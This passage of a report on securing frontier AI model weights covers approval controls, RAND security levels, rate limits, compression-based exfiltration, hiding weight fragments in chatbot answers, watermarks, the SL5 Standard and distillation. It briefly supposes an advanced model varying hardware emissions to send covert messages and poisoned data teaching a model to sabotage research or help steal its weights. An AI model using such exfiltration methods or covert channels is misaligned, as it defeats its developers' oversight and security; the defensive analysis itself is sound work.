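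### Require two people for sensitive actions

The next measure is to require a second person's approval for access to weights, which protects against one corrupt employee or one stolen account. In its May 2025 report on the safeguards for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic said that an employee requesting access has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval at the time. The permission then expires automatically.

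RAND applies the same principle to code. At SL3, at least two people must approve any change to sensitive software, and a security specialist reviews sensitive actions before they go ahead. SL4 adds a waiting period, for example 24 hours, before a change to the weights' interface takes effect. Without the delay, an attacker who had taken over several employees' computers could propose a change from one, approve it from another and put it into effect overnight before anyone noticed.

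Staff lose time waiting for approval, which does the most harm when a live service fails in the middle of the night. Companies therefore create emergency overrides, which an attacker could also use to avoid the approval step. Anthropic's report lists reducing "exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the work the company still had to do. Approval by a second person can also become a formality if that person approves 40 requests a day and has never refused one. Sending approvers an occasional fake request with an obviously bad reason would show whether they read the requests.

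### Watch insiders, including the ones on someone else's payroll

An insider programme combines screening, training and a safe way to report concerns. RAND wants background checks on all employees at SL3, and extensive screening every six months for those who can access the weights or other sensitive systems. It cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data. In almost 40% of the cases, others had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest.

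That figure is a good reason to make reporting easy, but it doesn't measure how many people behave in the same ways and steal nothing. A company that treats every report as evidence of guilt will therefore mistreat innocent staff, and colleagues will stop reporting. The company also loses some recruits because of screening. Thiergart argues that the American government's clearance process is too slow for AI companies and that they need something new.

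Security standards that cover "insiders" can differ greatly in which insiders they aim to stop. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, which it applied to Claude Opus 4, covered "basic insiders" but not sophisticated insiders or those whom a state had compromised. A company could meet that standard in full and still lose its weights to an engineer working for a foreign intelligence service.

Contractors are a common gap because the insider-threat programme usually covers only the company's own employees. A cloud provider's technician may have physical access to the servers, and an outside consultant may have an account with broad privileges. RAND says that any supplier whose staff, code or services could reach sensitive material must be about as secure as the company itself. Anthropic requires partners that run its models to have their own insider protections, access logs and regular test attacks. Such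 requirements achieve little unless someone visits the supplier to check that it meets them.

### Keep two layers, and pay someone to break them

At SL3, RAND requires two independent layers, each able to protect the weights even after an attacker has completely defeated the other. One layer could be an interface that can't copy the files, and the other could be a separate device that limits outgoing data. If one administrator can reconfigure both, they aren't independent. Keeping them independent requires duplicate equipment and separate staff, but researchers should barely notice.

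A company can test whether its second layer of security stops a team of hired attackers by giving them control of the first. RAND says that if either layer fails such a test, the company should treat its whole system as having failed.

At SL3, RAND recommends having an elite outside team test the defences. It says the team should get substantial funding, the system's design and code, employee logins, and any other access that would let it test more of the system. This access saves the testers months of work that a patient thief would put in. The exercise is expensive, and it gives outsiders detailed knowledge of the defences, so the company has to vet them as carefully as its own staff.

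Companies often weaken such tests by ruling out attacks on suppliers or on the people who approve access, and then report that nobody got in. Others receive a long list of faults and fix only the easy ones. Anthropic says outside audits of its first ASL-3 design produced important suggestions for improving it, which is a better sign than finding nothing to improve.

These controls need staff to run them. RAND's figure for SL3 is a security team of at least two dozen people or 5% of the company's staff, whichever is larger. In May 2025 Anthropic said 5.2% of its staff worked in security, counting "security-adjacent" roles.

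### Why slow data helps

An outbound rate limit caps how much data can leave a protected system per second. It works because model weights are very large, while most of what researchers and customers legitimately need, such as answers, charts and test scores, is small. If the limit is just high enough for these small outputs, the weights take a long time to transfer out.

The time needed to copy a file out is its size divided by the transfer rate. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so at one megabit (a million bits) per second, any thief would need 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

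A cap is also unusually easy to check. A server runs millions of lines of code, any of which could contain a flaw, but no software bug can make a slow cable send data faster. For this reason RAND wants hardware to enforce the limit at SL4. At that level the limit covers every network connection between the protected system and the outside world, and RAND suggests that the total data leaving each year be no more than 5% of the model's size. At SL3 a cap is only one of the options for controlling researchers' access.

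A company can start sooner with a looser cap in software, and at least one leading developer has done so. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced "preliminary" limits on the data leaving the systems that hold its weights, and said that unusual traffic could trigger a block. It described these limits as less common than its other controls. The announcement gives no figure for the cap. Anthropic wrote that it expected the limits to become low enough over time to make undetected theft very difficult, which implies that they weren't yet low enough.

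To set a limit, Anthropic's staff had to find out what data was leaving and why, and the company says that this improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. Other companies could expect the same benefit from the first month of measuring, before they block anything.

### How small a thief can make the weights

The transfer takes 93 days only if the thief sends the whole terabyte. Developers already compress models to make them cheaper to run, commonly to a half or a quarter of their original size. They stop around there because a model in service has to answer quickly and well. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) considers a thief who doesn't need the compressed model to run quickly. The thief can shrink the model further, even though this badly damages it, then send out the small file and repair the model afterwards with some extra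 training.

Researchers tried this on two openly published Qwen2 models, one with 1.5 billion weights and one with 7 billion. They compressed each model to three sizes, restored it, trained it a little more and tested it on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Bits per weight | Reduction in size | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights | 16 (original) | None | 56.5% |
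| | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5% |
| | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9% |
| | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4% |
| 7 billion weights | 16 (original) | None | 70.5% |
| | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5% |
| | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2% |
| | 1.5 | 11-fold | 48.5% |

The smaller model lost only 1.6 points when compressed to 1.15 bits per weight. AQLM, an established method designed for running models quickly, cut the same model's score to 23.5% at that size, no better than guessing. Brown and colleagues also gave the extra training to a model with random weights, and it scored 25.6%. The extra training alone could not supply the knowledge, so the compressed file must have retained it.

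The repair took a billion tokens of training text, about one seven-thousandth of the original model's training data. Nobody has tested whether that proportion holds for a model that cost $200 million to train, but if it does, the repair would cost less than $30,000.

The paper's main claim is that thieves could compress models 16-fold to 100-fold with little loss, but the evidence is weaker for the higher ratios. The 1.15-bit result, which the paper calls 16-fold, is about 14-fold. The larger Qwen model lost 22 points at 11-fold, but it had only a twentieth as much repair training, so the loss may come from the short repair rather than the model's size.

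The most alarming figure, 160-fold, comes from Meta's Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights. For that model, the researchers measured how closely the restored weights matched the originals but did not run full tests of the restored model.

A frontier model is far larger than any of these. Brown and colleagues found signs that larger models compress better, which would favour the thief. But a multiple-choice exam may not reveal compression damage that would ruin a long hacking task. A defender should assume that 14-fold compression is possible and treat 160-fold as a serious risk.

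### What compression does to the cap

The next table shows how long it takes to send a one-terabyte model at one megabit per second. The last column uses, for illustration, a 1% chance each day that the defender notices the transfer.

| Compression | Time to send | Chance of catching the thief first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93 days | 61% |
| 4-fold | 23 days | 21% |
| 16-fold | 6 days | 6% |
| 160-fold | 14 hours | Under 1% |

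A cap that seems low enough to protect the original file may give almost no protection against a compressed one. The defender can lower the cap or improve detection. If the daily chance of detection is 20%, a thief who needs six days would be caught about 73% of the time.

RAND foresaw part of this problem in 2024, when it told companies to assume that thieves would store each weight in half a byte and that even a quarter of a model might be dangerous. It recommended treating the model as at least ten times smaller than it is, and preferably smaller still. The result for the 1.5-billion-weight model suggests that a factor of ten is no longer enough.

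For SL4, RAND suggests a cap of 5% of the model's size per year, which leaves a larger safety margin. At that rate, an uncompressed copy would take 20 years to leave. Compressing it 16-fold would cut this to 15 months, which is still a long time for a thief to stay hidden. Compressing it 160-fold would cut it to about six and a half weeks. RAND says that setting the threshold properly needs more research. For SL5, it suggests a cap of 50 gigabytes a month, which covers drives and documents as well as network traffic. This would allow out more data than the 5% rule for any model under 12 terabytes, so a company at SL5 should apply both.

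The cap also has to cover all the machines together. If 10,000 servers each hold a copy of the weights and have their own limit of one megabit per second, an attacker who controls all of them can take a different ten-thousandth of the model from each. At that rate, one terabyte is gone in 13 minutes, before anyone has time to react.

The developer has to allow one large transfer, which is sending the complete weights of a finished model to every data centre that will run it. At the capped rate this would take months or years, so delivery needs a separate route that bypasses the cap. An attacker who can use that route also avoids the delay, so the developer should keep it closed between deliveries and open it only with the approvals required for a new copy.

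### Why a busy public service needs more than a cap

Caps work best on the systems used for training and research, where little data needs to leave. A popular chatbot is harder to protect because it has to send data out to serve its users. A service that produces 100,000 tokens a second, at four bytes each, sends out 400 kilobytes a second. At that rate, a terabyte could leave in about 29 days, or in under two days if it were compressed first. A cap of 5% of a two-terabyte model per year would allow only about 800 tokens a second. The company can't set the cap below its customers' normal traffic, so a cap alone can't protect the service.

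Brown and colleagues considered an attack in which the thief already controls the servers that run the model, but the defender inspects all outgoing traffic to check that it looks like ordinary answers. The thief opens many customer accounts and hides fragments of the weights in the answers those accounts receive. If the thief instead replaced every customer's answer with pieces of the model, somebody would complain.

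The model of this attack assumes 1.8 trillion weights at two bytes each. At the upper end of its assumptions, the thief controls 200,000 of 100 million active accounts and can use a tenth of each answer. The defender has a 0.1% chance each day of noticing the theft. The table shows the formula's results for these values, with the chance of success in brackets.

| What an average user receives each day | Uncompressed weights | Compressed 32-fold |
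|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 6,000 days (0.2%) | 188 days (83%) |
| Text and one image | 118 days (89%) | 3.7 days (over 99%) |
| Text, an image and 30 minutes of voice | 6 days (99%) | 4.5 hours (over 99%) |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 4 hours (over 99%) | 7 minutes (over 99%) |

The study's assumptions favor the thief. With 2,000 accounts instead of 200,000, stealing the compressed weights through text would take 51 years. The study also assumes the daily chance of detection stays the same however much data the thief sends, which Brown and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Copying data out in seven minutes should be easier to detect than copying the same amount over a year. Finally, the study assumes 32-fold compression, which is more than their own small model could take without a clear loss.

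The differences between the table's rows are more reliable than any single number in it. Adding one image a day makes the theft about 50 times faster, which is a larger effect than the compression has. Brown and colleagues therefore suggest separating the servers that hold the language model's weights from the ones that produce images and sound and send finished answers to customers. Only text has to leave the first group, so its cap can stay close to the top row of the table.

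The developer can also compress legitimate answers before they leave, an idea the paper credits to Greenblatt. If compression halves the size of the answers, the developer can halve the cap without slowing anyone down.

Inspecting traffic helps more here than on an office network. Servers that run a model do one narrow job, so traffic in a strange format or to an unfamiliar destination stands out. The amount of traffic is a poorer signal because customer demand rises and falls sharply.

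### Three defences in the weights themselves

Brown and colleagues also tested ways of changing a model so that stealing it becomes harder or easier to trace.

The first approach was to train the model to resist compression. The gain was noisy, and the weights became only 3% to 10% harder to compress, so a theft that would have taken six days would still take less than seven.

The second defence, which Shlegeris proposed in 2023, rearranges the weights at regular intervals without changing how the model behaves. Fragments that a thief collects in different weeks should then no longer fit together. The researchers tested an attack that undid the rearrangement for a single layer of the model with little effort, but recovering a whole model this way seemed much harder. The defence might delay a thief, but it would be unwise to count it as one of the two independent layers of defence.

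The most successful method tested was a forensic watermark, a hidden pattern in the weights that identifies a particular copy. The watermark held 128 bits, enough to record when and where the company had stored that copy. Adding it took a tenth of a second on one Nvidia A100 chip. It could still be read without errors after the model was trained on a further 1.2 million tokens.

That was a mild test, since repairing the compressed model took about 800 times as much training. It also didn't include a deliberate attempt to remove the mark, which a capable thief would make. Reading the mark requires a copy of the stolen weights, which the developer is unlikely to get if the thief is an intelligence service. The watermark is still easy enough to add that it is worth having. If a copy does turn up, the developer can learn which data centre it came from and look for the vulnerability there.

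## What it takes to withstand a state's top-priority operation

RAND's first three security levels mostly restrict people and software. Those restrictions fail against an intelligence service that has a zero-day in the software, a recruited insider, or a contact at the factory that made the server. SL4 is meant to withstand such a service's standard operations, and SL5 its top-priority ones.

### What SL4 adds

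At SL4, a company builds its security rules into hardware instead of trusting software and general-purpose machines to enforce them. Hardware limits outgoing data, and it protects the log of who used the weights so that an intruder who controls the network can't erase the evidence. Every outside connection to the weights runs through specialised equipment, and confidential computing protects the weights while the chips use them.

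The company also simplifies its systems until staff can check them by hand. Computers with access to the weights might have as few functions as a Chromebook, and they run only approved programs. Nobody may bring a phone near the servers.

Security staff get new duties: they look for zero-days, regularly try to steal the weights to test the defenses, and occasionally check employees' integrity, perhaps with a fake bribe. They also get more authority, so they can enforce a security rule even when it delays a product. RAND expects SL4 to reduce productivity much more than SL3 does, though its experts disagreed widely about how large the drawbacks and benefits would be.

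### Two versions of SL5

RAND's SL5 benchmark is even stricter. It requires the model to take the same time over every calculation, so that attackers can't learn anything from its timing. There must be no way to recover a lost encryption key, and engineers may not connect an outside device to diagnose a broken live system on the isolated network.

RAND's plan keeps the weights on a network with no outside connection, with one large exception for "production use", which means running the model for customers. To protect the copies that serve customers, RAND recommends developing a device like a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant box that uses a secret key without revealing it. The device would hold the weights and release only the model's answers. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked a secure module for weights eighth in importance among the field's tasks, but engineers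 still have to design one.

Thiergart and colleagues published a more detailed plan, version 0.1 of the SL5 Standard, in March 2026. It comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group whose technical side has about 100 people from AI developers, government and data-centre operators. The draft adds requirements to a general catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). This first version concentrates on measures that take years to prepare.

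Under the Standard, a developer avoids the problem of serving customers by using the protected model only internally. The Standard is meant mainly for developers close to fully automating AI research. Thiergart and colleagues expect such a developer's best model to create more value by doing research inside the company than by serving the public. If they are wrong, a developer will have to choose between selling access to its best model and protecting it to this standard.

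### An isolated network with weight enclaves

The network rules are meant to stop an attacker who breaks in remotely and copies the weights out. The SL5 network can include several offices and data centres, but it has no connection to any outside network. Within it, "weight enclaves" contain the protected models and every system that reads their weights, whether to train a model, run it or study how it works. Each enclave occupies a single facility, and hardware limits how much data can leave the enclave.

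Only code that the company has tested and signed may run in an enclave, so researchers can't program there interactively. Experiments written by an AI model run elsewhere on the SL5 network, in a confined environment. To stay under the output limit, the protected model could send out a short plan for a less capable model to carry out.

Traffic between sites passes through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so a flaw in one doesn't expose the data. Companies can buy such devices, but only the government and its contractors can get the higher-grade ones certified by the US National Security Agency (NSA). Thiergart and colleagues have not yet settled how low the enclave's output limit should be.

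### Buildings to the standard for secret facilities

An air gap doesn't protect against burglary, hidden microphones or an antenna in a van outside. American intelligence agencies keep their most sensitive material in facilities built to the ICD 705 directive, and the Standard applies a subset of the directive's rules to every area with network access to the protected models. The walls, floor and ceiling form an unbroken barrier, with no windows unless a safety code requires them. People enter one at a time through two interlocking doors. Wireless devices, cameras and microphones are banned.

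The building also has to contain the radio signals that electronic equipment gives off. In the enclaves, shielded racks cut the power of these signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion. The shielding also guards against the model itself, since Thiergart and colleagues think an advanced model might vary its hardware's emissions to send covert messages.

Nevo wrote in 2025 that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI and defend it against a capable state's high-priority operation. Thiergart and colleagues suggest that ICD 705 may need an update and extra rules for AI data centres. They also list as an open question how much a certificate would be worth, since the company's own security chief would issue it.

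### Chips that protect data from their own host

An AI chip depends on an ordinary computer, the host, to load its programs and move its data, so an intruder who takes over the host may get the weights. The Standard requires data to reach the chip encrypted. The chip must block the host's access before decrypting the data, and encrypt the results before restoring access.

The chip also encrypts everything it sends to other chips, in case someone taps the cables, and runs only code that has an approved signature. It has to resist physical attack too.

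Current products don't meet these requirements. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checks depend on a protected area of the host's processor, so an attacker who compromises that area can undermine both. Vendors of commercial confidential computing also don't claim that it resists physical attacks.

Current chips also lack a defence against composition attacks, in which an attacker combines permitted operations to get data out. Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design, addresses this by checking that operations run in an approved order, and it doesn't rely on the host's processor. A developer could instead merge many small operations into a few large ones and verify that no combination of them leaks data. This wouldn't require the chip maker's help, but it would complicate the developer's software.

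### Graded vetting and two-person access

The staffing rules address employees whom a foreign intelligence service has recruited or planted. Only people at the highest of the Standard's five vetting levels may enter a protected area without an escort, and at least two of them must always be present. Repair technicians need an escort throughout their visit. The company rescreens its most trusted staff every 13 months.

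These rules require a lot of people. Keeping two people on duty around the clock takes 336 hours of work a week, or at least nine full-time employees for each protected area, before allowing for holidays and illness.

The vetting is weaker than the government's. Applicants fill in a form modelled on the one for American security clearances, but the company can check their answers only against sources private firms may lawfully use. A recruit with a clean public record could pass. Privacy laws in California and Illinois may also limit how closely the company can monitor its staff. The Standard doesn't yet have an equivalent way to screen foreign citizens.

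### Supplier and data screening

A state can tamper with equipment before it reaches the building. The Standard therefore requires the company to assess all its suppliers continuously, pass its requirements on to subcontractors and inspect critical parts, for example with X-rays. The company should also buy from several suppliers where it can. That is difficult with AI hardware because few companies make it. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) notes that this gives buyers less influence over manufacturers.

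An attack can also arrive in data that the company deliberately imports. Corrupted training data might teach a model to sabotage research or help someone steal its weights. Under the Standard, the company keeps all outside data in a separate staging area until it passes automated screening, and people review what the screening flags.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that current methods can't reliably detect such material from a sophisticated attacker. The defence therefore needs a research breakthrough as well as money, and that breakthrough may not happen before the first SL5 facilities open.

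### One site or several

A developer may want to spread a training run over several sites to get enough chips and electricity. But the Standard confines each enclave to one facility and bans network connections between enclaves. Thiergart and colleagues recognise that this could make such training infeasible.

Suppose two sites train a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each. Each site works on different data, and they combine their corrections after every step to keep their copies of the model identical. If each correction is two terabytes and each step takes 30 seconds, the sites exchange corrections 259,200 times in a 90-day run. The link between them has to carry about 533 gigabits per second in each direction.

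RAND's suggested SL4 limit of 5% of the model's size per year would allow each site to send 100 gigabytes a year. At that rate, sending a single correction would take 20 years. Even if engineers compressed the corrections a thousandfold, each site could send only 50 a year.

| Arrangement | Exchanges in 90 days | What a thief has to defeat |
|---|---|---|
| One site | None needed | The enclave's output limit, or the building |
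| Two sites, link capped at 5% a year | None completed | The output limit at either site |
| Two sites, encrypted drives carried daily | 90 | The guards and encryption on a shipment, or either site |
| Two sites, fast encrypted link | 259,200 | The encryption devices, or either site |

The fast link could also carry the complete model in 30 seconds, which removes the main benefit of an output limit. Security then depends on the encryption devices and on the weaker of the two sites. A NIST draft on AI data centres warns that attackers could intercept training traffic sent between sites over public networks, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's summary, *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026). The corrections need as much protection as the weights, since anyone with the starting weights and all the later corrections could in principle calculate the finished model.

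Carrying drives by hand preserves the limit, but each site must complete 2,880 steps alone before the copies merge, so the model might learn less well. Thiergart and colleagues mention daily exchanges only as a speculative idea for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results.

A developer could spread the early part of training over less secure sites and move the model to an enclave before it became dangerous. This requires tests that detect the danger in time, and a thief who took the last snapshot before the move would avoid most of the training cost. Putting the whole run on one secure site is safer, but the developer then has to obtain enough land and electricity years before it needs them.

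### Why the work has to start years early

Thiergart and colleagues want SL5 to be achievable by 2028 or 2029, partly because OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, warns that without extra effort, no developer is likely to reach SL5 before AI automates AI research.

The three slowest jobs are difficult to speed up later:

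- **Buildings** need their shielding and unbroken walls designed in from the start.
- **Chips** need their security features before the manufacturer finalises the design. A developer that waits until a chip is on sale may have to wait years for a more secure one.
- **Vetting** requires investigators, legal advice and enough approved staff for every shift. If the company needs government checks, it may also need a classified contract or a new law.

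The task force wants developers to be able to put SL5 into effect within six months of deciding to. In that time a company could move its weights, disconnect its networks and impose the new rules on staff it had already vetted, but it couldn't construct a building or redesign a chip. It therefore has to pay for slow work like this in advance, though it can postpone the restrictions that hold back research. Nevo favours this approach because preparing the defences doesn't in itself slow AI development.

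Suppose, for illustration, that SL5 construction adds 10%, or $200 million, to the cost of a $2 billion data centre, and the developer has a 20% chance of needing it. If an ordinary building couldn't be converted and became worthless, the expected loss would be $400 million. In practice, the building could still run less sensitive models, so the loss would be smaller. Spending the extra $200 million early is worthwhile if the developer would lose more than half the building's value by being unable to convert it.

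The option also depends on switching SL5 on in time. Doing so won't recover a copy of the weights that has already been stolen, and it may not expose a spy who has already passed vetting.

### What is known about today's data centres

In April 2025, Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI security, published *America's Superintelligence Project* by Edouard and Jeremie Harris. The Harrises spent a year on the research and visited a major American technology company's data centre with former special-forces personnel who specialise in cyberespionage. They concluded that neither the data centres nor the AI developers could stop a capable state from stealing weights.

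"America's Superintelligence Project" says that sabotage costing as little as $20,000 could put a $2 billion data centre out of action for six months to a year, according to TIME, which saw a redacted version. The redactions cover the details of the attack, so outsiders can't check whether it would work or how much it would cost to prevent.

Repairs could take months because many critical components come mostly or entirely from China and already have waiting lists of several years. According to the report, China would probably delay deliveries of generators and transformers if it thought the United States was close to AI far beyond human ability. This dependence is easier to check than the $20,000 attack, since operators know where their equipment comes from and how long they wait for it.

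The other evidence is mostly anonymous. The Harrises heard of one attack that stole intellectual property from a leading company's AI data centre, and of a failed one that could have closed a similar site for months. They don't name the companies, and the stolen property may not have included weights. A former OpenAI researcher described two weaknesses that could let someone steal weights, and said that one went unfixed for months after someone reported it on the company's internal messaging system. OpenAI replied that the claims appeared outdated.

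Edouard Harris also warned that dozens of new data centres might be impossible to upgrade to the necessary level of security. He told TIME that even the most advanced sites under construction, including OpenAI's Stargate project, were probably vulnerable to the same attacks. If he is right, developers are ruling out SL5 now through their choice of buildings.

Existing standards would give limited help to an operator that wanted to improve its security. The Foundation for American Innovation compared several widely used standards with the needs of a data centre that trains frontier models for a single owner. It found that they were sound for the environments they were written for, but that they were not designed for AI training.

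One reason is that ordinary security equipment inspects traffic entering and leaving a building, but most traffic in a training cluster moves between its own chips, too fast for that equipment to inspect. Another is that management systems reach the whole cluster, so an attacker who takes over one can spread widely. The standards also include too little about protecting training snapshots. Finally, an operator may hesitate to shut down a cluster during an attack because leaving it idle wastes so much money.

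The foundation recommends adding AI-specific rules to an established standard, as Thiergart and colleagues have done. NIST's draft SP 800-239 covers access, management, computing and data storage, and discusses confidential computing as one way to improve security. NIST accepted comments on the draft until 25 September 2026.

According to *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security*, NIST's draft leaves buildings, power and cooling, supply chains and staff to a related project. It therefore omits most of what three of the SL5 Standard's five parts cover. The draft is voluntary for private companies, but earlier NIST standards have become requirements in government contracts.

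### What only governments can supply

Some defences against states depend on resources that only another state has, most obviously classified information about who is attacking and how. Nevo wants American intelligence agencies to send developers regular and emergency warnings, and to speed up security clearances so that more of the industry's staff can read the warnings.

Governments can also check job applicants against records that companies can't see. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked enhanced government background checks tenth among the most cost-effective priorities. Such checks may require new rules, and Nevo points to US nuclear regulation as a precedent.

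Testing is another gap, because a commercial team can imitate a criminal gang but lacks a state's secret tools. Nevo proposes that the NSA, US Cyber Command and the CIA test important AI systems every quarter by attacking them with zero-days, break-ins, deception and employee logins. He also wants the government to build small pilot facilities that run finished models. One of these could take in a model whose dangerous abilities were discovered only after training.

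Government help has downsides. An agency that finds a zero-day during a test might keep it for its own use. Staff with clearances may be unable to tell their colleagues why a piece of equipment must be removed. Foreign researchers may not qualify for clearances at all. A government can also attach conditions to its help or withdraw it, and closer involvement makes it easier for that government to get the weights. Developers in smaller countries may have no agency capable of staging a realistic attack.

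Voluntary help may also be too weak. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) draws on seven American security regimes, in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, to compare four approaches for AI. It rates voluntary cooperation, including shared intelligence, vetting and government testing, low on security because it would help only in some areas and only at companies that took part. Only standards enforced by law receive a high rating, but they would also place the heaviest burden on industry.

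Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, said that the developers could do a lot more "and should frankly be required to", according to The Free Press Journal.

### Can any of this stop a determined state?

Some security practitioners don't believe that a company can protect model weights it uses every day from a state that has made stealing them a top priority. The chips have to read the weights, people have to maintain the machines, and the attacker has years to find one person or component that fails. These practitioners also doubt that a company would fully accept the isolation and supplier rules, and expect it to adopt weaker rules and call them equivalent.

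RAND agrees that ordinary products and practices can't currently defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Its definition of SL5 is also cautious, requiring only that someone "could plausibly" claim that the system would thwart most top-priority operations. The main disagreement is therefore about a model that serves no outside customers and stays in a purpose-built facility.

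Supporters of SL5 reply that the aim is to make theft unlikely over a set period. One version of the goal is an 80% to 90% chance that a top-priority Chinese operation fails to steal the weights within two years. If the risk is constant, an 80% chance over two years means about an 11% chance of theft each year and a 57% chance that the weights survive five years. If a second state made an equally strong and independent attempt, the chance that both would fail for two years would be 64%.

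Two years could still be enough if openly published models stay less than a year behind the best closed ones. A model that speeds up AI research might stay valuable longer, because a thief could use it to build a better one.

No SL5 facility exists, so these percentages can't be tested. States have broken into isolated networks before, but failed attempts are more likely than successful ones to stay secret, so the public record probably makes such networks look weaker than they are. The critics have a strong case about a model that anyone can use online, but a weaker one about a small, isolated facility built to the full standard. Their prediction that companies will settle for less than SL5 is the easiest to check, because developers must order the buildings and chips soon to reach SL5 by 2029.

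### The cost in money and research speed

Nevo estimates that full-scale SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars. He gives no breakdown, and much of the money would presumably pay for chips and power that developers need anyway, so the extra cost of security could be much smaller. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also says that closing the security gaps will require substantial investment in hardware, software, staff and buildings, but that some improvements could come fairly quickly.

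There is no good measurement of how much research would slow down. Brianna Rosen, the former White House official, said that isolating systems, controlling suppliers and limiting access would slow the work and have a real economic cost, according to UDN's *FT：Anthropic、OpenAI系統安全防禦不足 遭大陸駭客入侵風險高*, a Chinese-language account of the Financial Times report. Signed code and the ban on interactive programming would probably cause much of the delay, since they affect every experiment that touches the weights.

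Suppose a developer is six months ahead of its nearest rival. If SL5 slowed its research by 10%, the lead would last five years, and if it slowed research by 25%, two years. If the weights were stolen and reached the rival, the lead could end in a day. If the leading developers all had to follow the same rules, the rules wouldn't make any of them fall behind the others, but they could all fall behind a foreign competitor that didn't have to follow them.

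The developer would also lose the income from selling its best model to the public. It could sell a less capable model instead and run it in ordinary data centres.

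## What a rival can obtain without stealing the weights

A developer that pays for SL5 can still lose its lead even if no one steals its weights. A rival can train its own model on the answers of a better one, learn the techniques behind it, or download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights for anyone to use. A rival gains less from stealing weights when these alternatives work well.

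### Learning from another model's answers

In distillation, a developer sends questions or tasks to a stronger model (the teacher), throws out the poor answers, and trains its own model (the student) to reproduce the rest. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, which carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, describes a case from 2024. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, turned them into 10,750 examples in two languages, and used these to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

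A student model trained on a teacher model's answers learns whatever those answers show, such as how to break a problem into steps or when to use a tool. It learns more if the answers include the teacher's reasoning, which developers often hide. It learns little about subjects the questions didn't cover.

A small student model also can't hold all of its teacher's knowledge. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, gives results for several Qwen2.5 models trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. AIME and MATH are sets of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA is a multiple-choice science exam on which guessing scores 25%.

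| Model | Weights active at once | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student nearly matched its teacher on MATH but scored 22 points lower on GPQA. A rival can therefore acquire one narrow skill cheaply, but it needs a large model of its own to match the teacher's full range.

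Nathan Lambert says in *How distillation is used today* that developers mainly use a teacher model's answers early in post-training, in sets of about a million prompts. The rival must then do a long process of filtering and reinforcement learning itself. Someone who steals the weights can skip all of that work, distil the model without account limits or bans, and read any reasoning that the developer hides from customers.

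### The advisory of September 2026

On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*, the agencies say the companies have extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024. The targeted models included versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

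| Company | What the agencies allege |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Since late 2024, extracted reasoning, writing and specialised skills from all four model families |
| Moonshot AI | Since mid-2025, used Claude and GPT to improve its Kimi models at programming and mathematics |
| Alibaba | In late 2025, distilled Claude and GPT-5 for its Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Extracted reasoning and reinforcement-learning data, and tried to manipulate Claude Code |
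| StepFun | In late 2025 and early 2026, extracted reasoning and programming skills |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026, extracted billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus |

A US intelligence advisory describes a grey market of "transfer stations", which relay requests to American models while hiding the country they come from. Operators spread requests over pools of paid accounts, and their systems switch routes automatically when a provider blocks one. Some prompts ask a model to imagine the reasoning behind an answer it has just given, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

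The agencies assess that all this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web points out that this doesn't mean the government directed it. The Reuters review supports that distinction. It found documents in which the Chinese government encourages distillation in industry, but none in which it tells companies to distil American models.

MeriTalk lists three steps that the agencies recommend to American developers:

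- Get better at detecting unusual accounts, prompts and patterns of use, such as a subscription that runs day and night without a pause.
- Subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers, so that the data is worth less.
- Share intelligence with other developers, cloud companies and the services that resell access.

The second step can harm innocent customers. Suppose 1,000 of a million heavy users are distillers, and a detection system catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 distillers and 9,990 ordinary customers, so the developer would give worse answers to about 11 honest users for every distiller, without telling any of them. The agencies do say developers should inform safety researchers and outside evaluators when they change a model's behaviour.

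The Next Web reports that none of the six companies responded to requests for comment. *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*, in The Straits Times, reports that Moonshot declined to comment to the news agency AFP. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, reports that China's commerce ministry responded by calling distillation a neutral technique that developers use worldwide, including in the United States.

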